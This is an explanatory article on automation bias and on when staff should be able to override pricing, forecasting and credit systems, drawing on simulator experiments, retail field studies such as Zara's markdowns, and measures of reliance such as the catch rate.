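# Automation Bias and Unnoticed Errors in Business and Marketing Decisions

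## What automation bias is and how it was first measured

Many businesses use software that recommends routine decisions, such as what price to charge, how much credit to extend or which applicants to shortlist. In an invented example, a garden-tools retailer's pricing system proposes new prices every morning, and an analyst approves them. One morning the system proposes cutting a hedge trimmer from £89 to £59 to match a competitor. The competitor's web page, which the analyst could open in a few seconds, shows that £59 is the price of a spare battery. She approves the cut. A week later, a supplier emails her that it has raised the cost of a lawnmower above the retailer's selling price. The system does not read supplier emails and raises no alert, and the analyst never checks the lawnmower's price.

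Both mistakes are cases of automation bias, which means using an automated cue as a substitute for seeking and weighing other evidence. The cue may be a recommendation, a score, an alarm or the absence of an alarm. Approving the trimmer's new price was a commission error, which means following an automated recommendation that other available evidence shows to be wrong. Overlooking the lawnmower was an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. The contrary evidence must be available because, if nothing within the analyst's reach had contradicted the system, more care on her part would have changed nothing, and the fault would lie in the system or its data.

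Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes it is working. It is a habit, whereas the two kinds of error occur in single decisions. An analyst who has stopped opening competitors' pages is complacent even in a month when every proposed price happens to be right. Researchers disagree about whether complacency and automation bias are separate things. Romeo and Conti (2025) describe this disagreement in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies, and then use the two terms interchangeably. A separate term is useful to managers because they can observe complacency before it does any harm.

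Over-reliance means accepting automated advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it or only partly following it when it is right. One person can do both, for example by approving bad recommended discounts and reducing good recommended price rises. Under-reliance has its own literature, much of it on algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe only how cases turned out, not what the person was thinking or whether a sensible person would have acted differently.

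### Who acts when nobody intervenes

The consequences of not checking a system's output depend on what the system does by default. Some systems only advise, and nothing happens until a person acts, as when a loan officer sees a score and then makes the decision. Others act unless someone stops them. A stock system might send its purchase orders at six every evening, and a buyer can cancel any of them before then. Others act alone, so no person sees an individual decision before it takes effect. Automated bidding for online advertisements usually works this way because there are too many bids, placed too quickly, for anyone to read. The marketing team sees totals afterwards.

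When the system advises, a log can record even a careless approval. When it acts unless stopped, the log looks the same whether a buyer checked the order and agreed with it or never looked at it. When it acts alone, nobody follows a recommendation on any single bid, so the danger is mostly omission errors and complacency. The team sees no warning in the totals and concludes that the bids are sound. A company can also move between these arrangements without deciding to. For example, if a manager approves recommendations two hundred at a time, a system meant to advise is in practice acting alone.

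### The simulator experiment

Research on automation bias began in aviation. According to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), Mosier and colleagues coined the term after observing both omission and commission errors among pilots in a simulated flight. Errors by people who have an aid do not show that the aid is responsible, since people without one might have missed the same things. Skitka described an experiment that compared people with and without an aid in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center. She published the work with Mosier and Burdick in 1999.

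Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, 40 of them with an automated aid. Each did several tasks at once on a screen. The most demanding was to keep a symbol continuously on a moving target with a joystick. A map showed their aircraft passing markers, and at each marker they had to press one of two buttons. They also watched a set of gauges that drifted up and down. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the matching button, or a reset button if the gauges went red together. Participants faced 100 such events across eight sessions of just over eight minutes each.

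The aided group had an extra panel that displayed messages announcing events and telling participants what to do. This aid gave no message on six events, and on another six it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka describes it as 94% reliable at announcing events and 94% reliable at giving correct directives, which made it right on 88 of the 100 events. The experimenters told participants in advance that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, and that every other instrument was always accurate. Participants could therefore resolve any conflict by checking the other instruments, which took no expertise.

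Of the six events that the aid missed, aided participants failed to respond to an average of 2.44, or about 41%. Participants without the aid failed to respond to 0.18, or about 3%, on identical events with identical instruments. (The report's discussion gives the aided group 65% accuracy on these events, but 2.44 misses out of six leaves 59%.) On the six events with a wrong directive, aided participants followed the directive 3.92 times on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. The wrong-directive results have no comparison group because participants without the aid received no directives.

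Aided participants still did better over the whole experiment, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The averages, with the middle rows worked out by subtraction, fit together like this:

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
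| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is inferred from the unaided group's total. The comparison slightly favors that group, because its members had no directive to resist. Even so, people with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. A company that compared only the totals before and after installing such a system would correctly see an improvement, but it would miss that its people had become much worse at catching the system's failures, which it was relying on them to do.

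The aid alone would have been right on 88 of the 100 events. People who had both the aid and a set of perfect instruments scored 88.67, which Skitka describes as almost exactly the automation's level. They corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but made about five mistakes of their own on events where the aid was right, so their checking added less than one correct response in a hundred.

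### Deference without admiration

The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability. In a questionnaire after the session, they put it at about 81% for announcing events and 82% for giving correct directives, when the true figure was 94% for both. All of them correctly recalled that the gauges were always accurate. Yet they followed the aid in about two-thirds of the cases where it conflicted with the gauges.

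People can defer to a machine without believing that it is excellent. Businesses may therefore gain little from reminding staff that the system makes mistakes, because staff may already believe it. A staff survey that shows healthy scepticism is also poor evidence that anyone is checking the system's work. However, participants gave their estimates at the end, when they may have noticed some of the failures, so they could have thought more highly of the aid in the early sessions.

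The differences between individuals are harder to interpret. Participants who said the aid had helped them respond more accurately made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors. Skitka also writes that the participants who rated the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. But in her table, errors correlate negatively with the estimated share of events on which the aid *failed*. Taken at face value, this means that people who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors. This reading seems more likely, since people who catch failures can report them. Either way, the group averages are stronger evidence, because the analysis included only 39 people.

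### Why people defer

Psychologists usually offer three explanations for automation bias. People may rely on a recommendation to save the time and thought that checking takes. They may believe the machine's analysis is better than their own. Or they may share responsibility with the machine and make less effort, as people in a group tend to do when several of them are responsible for one task.

Of these explanations, the simulator results best support the one about responsibility. Aided participants did not find the session easier than unaided ones, did not report less effort, and did no better with the joystick, so if the aid saved them effort, Skitka's measurements did not show it. The reliability estimates are evidence against a general belief in the machine's superiority. Participants who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation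 for commission errors, 0.66, was the highest in the study. But they answered that question after the task, and someone who has relied on an aid for an hour may well describe it afterwards as having been in charge. Experiments that vary how accountable people are for their decisions test this explanation more directly.

Explanations based on effort, belief and responsibility concern people's motives and opinions, but in 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey put more weight on attention. In Romeo and Conti's summary, Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional and decision-making mechanisms. A person with several demands to meet shifts attention to the work that only they can do and away from whatever the system appears to be handling. When the system fails, they miss contrary evidence in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.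 Being busy is enough for this to happen, even if the person doesn't trust the system very much.

Three further experiments by Skitka fit this account well. She gave students written emergencies in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and told them how reliable each source was. In one, a flight computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed that the second was failing, and the student had to choose which engine to shut down. The preference for the computer disappeared. With +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, the averages were 0.01 for an aircraft, −0.01 for a car and 0.04 for a nuclear plant. In the aircraft case, students tended to choose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen because people do not look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it.

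That conclusion deserves some caution because the students made hypothetical choices, with no time limit or joystick to operate. The questions also stated how reliable each source was, which made the sensible answer easy to find. Students differed in ways the averages don't show, with one cluster leaning mildly towards the flight computer and another towards the gauges.

The written emergencies also suggested another explanation for part of the original result. In the nuclear case, students tended to favour whichever source indicated a shutdown, following the computer when it did (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when they did (−0.38). In the simulator, the aid's wrong directives typically called for an action when the gauges indicated that none was necessary, so some of those 3.92 commission errors may reflect a preference for acting. The same ambiguity would arise with a pricing system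 that only ever recommends price changes.

The students in the simulator had to operate a joystick alongside their other work, whereas a pricing analyst may have only one task. Romeo and Conti report that an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single-task work too, and that the bias grows as the system's output becomes harder to verify. The students could verify the output by glancing at a gauge, but verifying a demand forecast or a credit score can take an afternoon. This gives some reason to expect more deference in commercial work than the students showed, although it is an inference from the mechanism, not a measurement.

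### When reliance is reasonable

Alberdi and colleagues object to terms such as "over-reliance" and "complacency". They argue that these terms blame errors on the operator's attitude and lead designers to treat training as the cure, when many of the same errors have other causes. Their evidence comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. The software reduced some specialists' errors on some cases and increased some specialists' errors on others. The harmful effects could occur even among specialists who said they mistrusted the tool.

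They call one of the causes "normative reliance", meaning reliance that fits a rational decision process. In another invented example, a finance team receives 10,000 invoices, of which 100 contain errors. Software flags 95 of the faulty invoices and, by mistake, 500 correct ones. Of the 9,405 unflagged invoices, five contain errors, or about one in 1,900. A reviewer who spends her time on the flagged invoices and skims the rest is behaving sensibly. She will probably still miss most of the five errors, and anyone who looks only at those five will call her complacent.

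A different problem arises when a team can handle only a limited number of alarms. A screening programme, for example, can recall only so many patients. If the software's prompts lead to more recalls, readers may compensate by requiring stronger signs before they recall anyone the software did not mark. They may miss fewer cancers in total but still miss some they would have caught before they used the software. A fraud team that can investigate only a fixed number of cases per day faces much the same problem.

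False alarms can do damage even when people don't defer to the software. Checking them takes time and concentration, and it is easy to dismiss a correct alert among obviously wrong ones and miss a real problem. Training people to be more suspicious of the software would, if anything, make that worse.

The objection applies in part to the simulator study. Acting on the aid's directives without checking them was right 94% of the time, and a student with a joystick in one hand had some reason to save effort. But the unaided students responded to nearly all of the six events that the aid missed, and their tracking was no worse, so the aided students could have checked the gauges too. I think there is a stronger case for calling the students' behaviour a bias than for saying the same of many working professionals. The finance reviewer above, for example, has no quick and perfect gauge to consult.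 An accepted error alone does not show that a reviewer was careless. That judgement also depends on how much effort the check would have taken, how often it would have found something, and how much harm a miss does.

### The evidence for AI tools

Skitka's aid was a simple message panel, but automation bias persists with current AI tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI for policymakers. The report also finds that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The first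 result supports the effort explanation more directly than anything in the simulator. The second suggests that people's opinions of the machine matter, although the students showed that automation bias can occur without a high opinion of it.

The same survey cites a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their text and their own opinions moved towards the views in the model's suggestions. The older definitions fit this case less well, because people in the simulator could use a gauge to show that the aid was wrong, while a slanted draft may contain no single statement that a reader could disprove with other evidence.

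The existence of automation bias is better established than its size. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, so neither the simulator's two-thirds nor any other single rate can be applied to a pricing desk or a lending team. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of national security decisions, criticized earlier experiments because they tended to use fairly small samples from the United States alone. More evidence has accumulated since then. The 35 studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed had 19,774 participants in total, and 20 of the studies date from 2023 and 2024. Researchers still mostly lack access to records of how people use these systems in real settings, and studies that follow the same users long enough to show whether they check less over time.

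## Deciding which decisions a person should be able to override

Deferring to a system is often the right thing to do. In Skitka's simulator, the students' checking added almost nothing to what the aid would have scored alone. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that most firms nevertheless let managers override their decision tools, because the managers might have private information, meaning relevant knowledge that the system does not use. Sometimes they do, but they can also replace good recommendations with worse ones, and checking takes time either way. Whoever sets up the process should therefore start by working out where human judgement improves on the system's recommendations.

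### The case for deferring

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites decades of research in which evidence-based formulas predicted better than people did, on subjects including employee performance and product demand. Yet people often refuse to use such formulas. In an experiment the same researchers published in 2015, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and had to rely either entirely on an algorithm or entirely on their own judgement. Most chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its record. Those who had seen it make mistakes were much more likely to choose the human forecasts, even when they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers named this reluctance algorithm aversion.

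Logg, Minson and Moore reached the opposite conclusion in *Algorithm appreciation*, finding that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. The two findings may be compatible, since Dietvorst's participants also favoured the algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. No demand forecast is exactly right, so staff who use a forecasting system see its mistakes every week, and aversion seems the more likely problem among experienced users.

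How people rate their own judgment also affects whether they rely on an AI. In a fact-checking task, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and less because they had too little confidence in the AI. An online hiring experiment with 754 managers is consistent with this. When the researchers told managers how well they had done at hiring, the share who delegated to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises 39 papers in *Management Science*.

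The Spanish fashion retailer Zara encountered this reluctance when it introduced software to recommend markdowns for its end-of-season sales. The software forecast demand and searched for the prices that would maximize revenue, and one manager per country made the final decisions. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. Managers' incentive pay was proportional to the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the autumn-winter 2010 campaign, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores accepted 61.0% of the recommended prices, and managers of franchise countries accepted 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged.

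Before they had the software, managers usually cut a price when the stock looked unlikely to sell out before the sales ended. They also merged groups of products into one price, which left them fewer prices to set. They seem to have continued doing both. In the countries with Zara's own stores, managers departed from the recommendation 39% of the time on average, and the probability of a departure rose by 0.91 percentage points for each extra week the stock would take to sell out. Cutting prices to clear stock conflicts with the goal of raising revenue, because a cut deep enough to sell the last few jumpers also lowers the price of those that would have sold for more. The managers also read the sell-out date off the software's own screen, so it wasn't information the software lacked.

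The cost of these overrides to Zara is less certain. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works, states that managers who deviated more often from the recommendations achieved less revenue. The paper's evidence for this is a plot comparing countries' average adherence with a revenue measure, but countries differ in many other ways. The pilot is better evidence, but it tested the software as a whole, not individual overrides.

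Zara responded by showing managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect. A year later it added each manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers in own-store countries. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no randomised comparison. The franchise managers who had adhered least improved most and those who had adhered most began to adhere less, which would happen to some extent by chance. Still, the average rise suggests that some of the overriding came from managers pursuing a different goal from the one the software was set to maximise. A company should settle which goal it wants before deciding whether managers can override the software.

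Kesavan and Kushwaha measured the cost of overrides more directly, in a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle but reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a tool can learn most of what a merchant knows from a mature product's long sales record, while a newer product gives it less data to learn from. Abolishing all overrides would have raised average profitability, but abolishing them only for the older products would have raised it more.

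### Where overriding has paid

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later field experiment at a car-parts chain, in which merchants could change the inputs to the forecast and the inventory algorithm did the rest. These overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The gains were largest for products that had high margins, had little historical data or came from large suppliers.

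The result for products with little data fits the earlier experiment's result for growth-stage products. High margins probably matter because each sale saved by a correct adjustment is worth more. The supplier effect is harder to explain, though merchants may hear more from large suppliers about promotions and shortages. The experiment also showed that forecast accuracy alone is a poor way to judge such a system. A merchant who makes forecasts slightly worse on average can still raise profit by improving them for the products that earn the most.

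The −5.77% and +4.92% figures come from separate experiments, which may have differed in much besides the point at which merchants stepped in, so comparing them doesn't show that people should adjust inputs and never outputs. There is still a good argument for adjusting inputs. A merchant who knows that a local garage chain is about to double its orders knows something about demand, but that doesn't tell her how many parts to stock, which also depends on margins, delivery times and the cost of unsold goods. If she enters the change in demand, the algorithm can still do the calculation, which it does better than she would.

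Laboratory work by Flicker (2025), which the same introduction summarises, supports this argument. Flicker's method corrects managers' forecasts for known biases and converts them into demand estimates, which the firm can use to work out its orders. Across eight experiments, the method did better than both the orders people placed directly and algorithms working without human input.

An override that seems to draw on private information can instead reflect someone's private preference. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of managers who could overrule a model's advice on which products to stock in company stores and independent ones. For company stores, only 7% of their overrides were downward, meaning that they made a store less likely to stock something the model had recommended. For independent stores the figure was 37%,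 in line with the owners' preferences, and the overrides there made stocking worse because the rejected products would often have sold. The study found that managers' discretion was most useful when the model had little history to work from or conditions were uncertain.

Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They tested four arrangements, varying how rich the information was and whether the algorithm disclosed its reasoning. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that people and the algorithm together did better than either did alone in all four arrangements.

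The gain had to come from disagreement, because an evaluator who accepts every recommendation produces the same decisions the algorithm would have made alone and adds the cost of her salary. Disagreement was not enough by itself, though, and collaboration was much more valuable when evaluators overruled the algorithm because they had noticed inconsistencies in its output. Such inconsistencies are a second legitimate reason for an override, besides private information. An evaluator who knows nothing about the applicant beyond the file may still see that the recommendation does not fit it.

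A company therefore can't judge its process by the agreement rate alone. People may agree with a system because it is good or because they have stopped checking it, and their overrides may correct errors or, as with Zara's markdowns, make decisions worse. The size of an override doesn't show whether it was a good one either. In their review of earlier work, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite one study in which deviations from the prescribed course helped only if they were small, and another in which only large ones helped.

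### Giving the system the same weight every time

Even people who have private information tend to use it badly. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) describes a habit called naive advice weighting. People take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and they don't change the weights when they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks.

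In an invented example, an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 1,000 bottles of water next week, and the manager expects 1,400. She gives the two figures equal weight and orders 1,200. If she expects more because of a festival that is missing from the algorithm's data, demand will be 1,400 and she will be 200 short. If there is no festival and her higher figure is noise, such as a hunch from one good Saturday, demand will be 1,000 and she will have 200 too many. Giving the figures equal weight makes her rely too much on the algorithm in the festival week and too little in an ordinary week.

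Telling her to trust the algorithm more would not solve the problem. If she gave it three-quarters of the weight, she would order 1,100 bottles, 300 too few in the festival week and 100 too many in the ordinary week. If she gave it one-quarter, she would order 100 too few in the festival week and 300 too many in the ordinary week. Her errors over the two weeks add up to 400 bottles whatever fixed weight she chooses, so she can only do better by telling the two kinds of week apart. The average weight she gives to advice, a common measure of reliance, would still look moderate.

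Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the first, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. They tended to give those predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, the researchers told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Prediction error fell by 25% because participants were better at recognising when they knew something the algorithm didn't.

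In the third experiment, the researchers tried to stop participants averaging at all by steering them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Error fell by 34%. The water example shows why this might help. Suppose the manager's 1,400 consists of 1,050 for a normal week and 350 for the festival. The algorithm's estimate of 1,000 for a normal week is probably better than hers, but it has no estimate for the festival. She should therefore add her 350 to the algorithm's 1,000 and order 1,350, without averaging in her own total.

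Most teams that run a pricing or forecasting system could write a list of its inputs this week. The list may reduce errors less among merchants with years of experience, who, unlike online participants, have old habits with these products to give up. Fuller explanations may also have a different effect. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues argue in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* that the effect of transparency on people's use of advice depends on how complex the algorithm is.

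A list of inputs can also mislead. The list includes last year's sales but may not include the festival. If the same festival took place in the same week last year, those sales already include its effect, and a manager who adds 350 bottles because the festival isn't listed will count some of its customers twice.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modeled mathematically how it affects people who receive advice from an AI. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Based on one flag alone, the probability of disease is about 6.5%. If both flag the patient after looking at different evidence, it is about 83%.

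The condition about different evidence is essential. Suppose both have read the same X-ray in the same way and so always agree. The second flag then adds nothing, and the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks the correlation will believe it is 83%. A fraud analyst could make the same mistake if he finds a payment suspicious because of its size and takes the system's flag as confirmation, when the system flagged it for the same reason.

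In the model, the effect of adding an AI is the value of the information it adds to what the person already has, minus a penalty for the person's misuse of it. If the penalty is larger than the value, the person decides worse with the AI than without it. Both terms depend on the overlap, which Amin and colleagues define as the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

In a simplified, invented case, a manager estimates demand by averaging four independent and equally reliable signals, such as enquiries, recent sales, a supplier's report and the weather. An average of *n* such signals has an expected squared error of 1/*n*, so hers is 1/4. The system also averages signals. The manager combines the two estimates, weighting each by the number of signals behind it, which would be correct if they had no signals in common.

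| Signals the system uses | Manager alone | System alone | Manager with system, counting shared signals twice | Best possible use of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of hers, none new | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.250 |
| One of hers, one new | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.222 | 0.200 |
| All four of hers, four new | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.125 |

In the first row, the system adds no new information, and using it makes the manager less accurate because two of her four signals now count double. In the second, the system alone is much less accurate than she is, but it helps her because half of the information it uses is new to her. In the third, the system is so accurate that she makes its estimate worse by mixing in signals it already contains, so it is best to let the system decide alone.

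Amin and colleagues derive roughly this sequence. With low overlap, an AI first improves the person's decisions and, as it gets better, eventually does best alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, so a company should withhold it until it improves. With high overlap, giving the person the AI's advice is never the best option, and the company should let either the person or the AI decide alone. They also argue that overlap stays fairly constant as AI systems improve, as long as the systems draw on the same pool of data. If so, a more accurate version of the same tool would not fix double counting. New kinds of data could change the overlap, as could a change in what staff spend time finding out.

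These results come from a model, so they shouldn't be used to set a threshold for a pricing desk. The conclusion that the system eventually does best alone assumes that people never learn to use its advice better. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse after seeing an informative recommendation. But the model does give a reason to distrust the common argument that a reviewer should be kept because she is experienced. If her experience consists of the same sales history that trained the system, it overlaps with the information the system already uses, and a different kind of knowledge would be more useful.

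### A test for allocating decisions

These studies suggest questions to ask about each type of decision before giving anyone the power to override it, but they do not provide a formula.

The most important consideration is whether staff know something that the system does not use. Someone should be able to name the kind of information in advance, such as a festival, a supplier's email or a customer's plan to close a branch. "Local knowledge" is too vague. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that gave local managers authority over prices, which in theory would let them use what they knew about their area. The managers did not begin to use this authority for two months, and then they tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. If nobody can name the information that staff would add, they probably should not adjust individual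 recommendations.

People should still be able to stop a system that has plainly broken. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention an automated pricing failure that put thousands of products on sale at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. A person can see that a one-penny price is wrong without any special insight into demand. A company can therefore let people halt the system without letting them adjust its ordinary recommendations.

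How often overrides need to be right depends on how much a correct one saves and how much a mistaken one costs. In an invented example, staff make 100 overrides, of which 30 are correct. If a correct override saves £1,000 and a mistaken one costs £100, the overrides save £23,000 overall, even though most of them are wrong. They would break even if only one in eleven were right. If both amounts are £300, the same 100 overrides lose £12,000. A company that scores its staff on the percentage of correct overrides would give them the same score in both cases.

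The speed of feedback also matters. A retailer learns within days whether a price change sold more lawnmowers, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Where feedback is slow, staff cannot tell whether their overrides help and may keep a bad habit for a long time. The system's errors also take longer to surface. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to keep overrides narrow and tie them to facts that someone can check at the time, without assuming that either the staff or the system is right.

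When results come quickly, a company can test its overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested managers' changes to algorithmic prices by blocking some of the proposed changes and letting others through. Their first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries. A smaller retailer could do the same with a few hundred products, as long as it chooses at random which changes to let through.

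One option in a decision is often easier to reverse than the other. Zara's rules did not allow a price to rise again during the sales, so an unnecessary cut was permanent, while a manager who held a price could still cut it the following week. Managers also could not separate two groups of products once they had merged the groups' prices. When Zara's managers departed from the software's recommendations, they mostly did so by making cuts it had not recommended, which they could not undo. In a process like that, a company could reasonably let staff delay a recommended cut on a modest suspicion but require a specific reason for a cut that the system did not recommend.

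The test gives different answers for different decisions at the garden-tools retailer from the first section. For the daily prices of established products, staff rarely know anything that the system lacks, results arrive quickly, and a bad price can be corrected the next day. The system can set these prices within limits, and staff can stop it when something breaks. The hedge trimmer is an exception, because the analyst could see from the competitor's page that the system had matched the wrong product. She should be able to act on a visible contradiction like this, which is the kind the loan evaluators used. For the first order of a new product, there is no sales history, a buyer may have spoken to the supplier and to other shops, and the company cannot return unsold stock. Here the buyer should estimate demand and let the system calculate the quantity.

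Whether a person should be able to override the system can also vary between cases of the same type. In Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checking task, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the uncertain ones to people, who also saw its prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added very little. A business could divide its credit applications or invoices similarly, but only if the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. To find out, the business would need to check the confident cases from time to time.

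One reason to allow overrides even where people have little to add is that they may otherwise ignore the system. Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test, with the help of a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to accept or reject the model's forecasts as a whole. Others could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with their own. People who could make changes were considerably more likely to choose the model, and they predicted better as a result. In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to their willingness to use the model. In a third, people who could make only limited adjustments performed better in the long run than those who could adjust forecasts freely.

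Letting staff adjust forecasts within narrow limits may therefore suit companies where staff are free to disregard the system, as Zara's franchise managers were. The adjustments will often make the forecasts slightly worse, but the company accepts this so that people will use them. Where use of the system is already compulsory, the company gains less from allowing adjustments, and they are justified only if they add information the system lacks.

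## Measuring whether reviewers defer too much

A company that lets people override a system should check whether they override it when it is wrong. The agreement rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, is the easiest figure to track because it requires only a log of recommendations and decisions. However, it cannot reveal over-reliance, because accepting a bad recommendation raises it as much as accepting a good one.

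In a hypothetical example, a lender's system recommends accepting or refusing 1,000 credit applications, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong. The reviewers agree with 970, or 97%. Of their 30 overrides, 15 fix an error and 15 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. Their catch rate, the share of the system's wrong recommendations that they correct, is 15 out of 50, or 30%. They missed 35 errors and added 15, so the lender makes 50 wrong decisions, as many as it would have made without review.

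Other teams could have the same agreement rate and get very different results:

| Team, each with 97% agreement | Errors fixed | Errors created | Catch rate | Wrong decisions after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every override is right | 30 | 0 | 60% | 20 |
| Half the overrides are right | 15 | 15 | 30% | 50 |
| No override is right | 0 | 30 | 0% | 80 |

Setting a target for the agreement rate would not help. Perfect reviewers would agree with 95% of these recommendations, but so would reviewers who overrode 50 right ones and accepted all 50 wrong ones, leaving the lender with 100 wrong decisions.

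The middle team is not overriding at random. It overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations and 1.6% of the right ones, so it is 19 times as likely to override a wrong one. But right recommendations are also 19 times as common, and the two effects cancel out. Suppose the lender improves the system until only 10 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and the reviewers keep the same habits. They will fix 3 errors and create about 16, which leaves about 23 wrong decisions instead of 10. The review has become harmful although the reviewers have not changed, and the agreement rate has risen to 98%. (These counts treat all errors as equally costly.)

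### Better measures and what they need

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. They point out that neither the agreement rate nor the share of decisions people change after seeing advice shows whether they relied on it appropriately. Judging this requires knowing which advice was right. Some measures also need the reviewer's judgement from before they saw the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments recorded this.

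| Measure | Calculation | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catch rate | Wrong recommendations that reviewers correct ÷ all wrong recommendations | The right answer |
| Reliance on wrong advice | Wrong recommendations that reviewers accept ÷ all wrong recommendations | The right answer |
| Reliance on right advice | Right recommendations that reviewers accept ÷ all right recommendations | The right answer |
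| Right-to-wrong switching | Right first judgements that reviewers abandon for wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements followed by wrong advice | The right answer and a first judgement |
| Wrong-to-right switching | Wrong first judgements that reviewers abandon for right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements followed by right advice | The right answer and a first judgement |
| Weight of advice | (Final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | A first estimate |

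The lender's reviewers accept 98.4% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. When a decision has only two options, the rate of reliance on wrong advice is 100% minus the catch rate. With prices or forecasts, the two rates can add up to less than 100%, because a reviewer may reject a wrong price and replace it with another wrong one.

A first judgement helps separate two possible causes of a low catch rate. Suppose two teams each catch 15 of the 50 errors. Reviewers in the first team judged 40 of the 50 cases correctly on their own, then abandoned 25 of those judgements when they saw the system's recommendation. Reviewers in the second team judged only 15 correctly and kept all 15. The first team defers too much, with a right-to-wrong switching rate of 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. The second team never abandons a correct judgement, but it can't recognise most of the errors, so telling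 it to be more independent wouldn't help it catch more.

*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, draws the same distinction between people persuaded by wrong advice and people who would have been wrong anyway. It adds that someone who follows correct advice may have reached the same answer alone. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

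Switching rates are easy to misread because people calculate them as shares of different things. The first team's 25 switches are 62.5% of the right first judgements that wrong advice contradicted, 50% of the system's wrong recommendations, and 2.5% of all 1,000 cases. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. They generally did better with the AI, but abandoned correct assessments for wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% means that the experts resisted 93% of the AI's errors only if it is a share of those errors.

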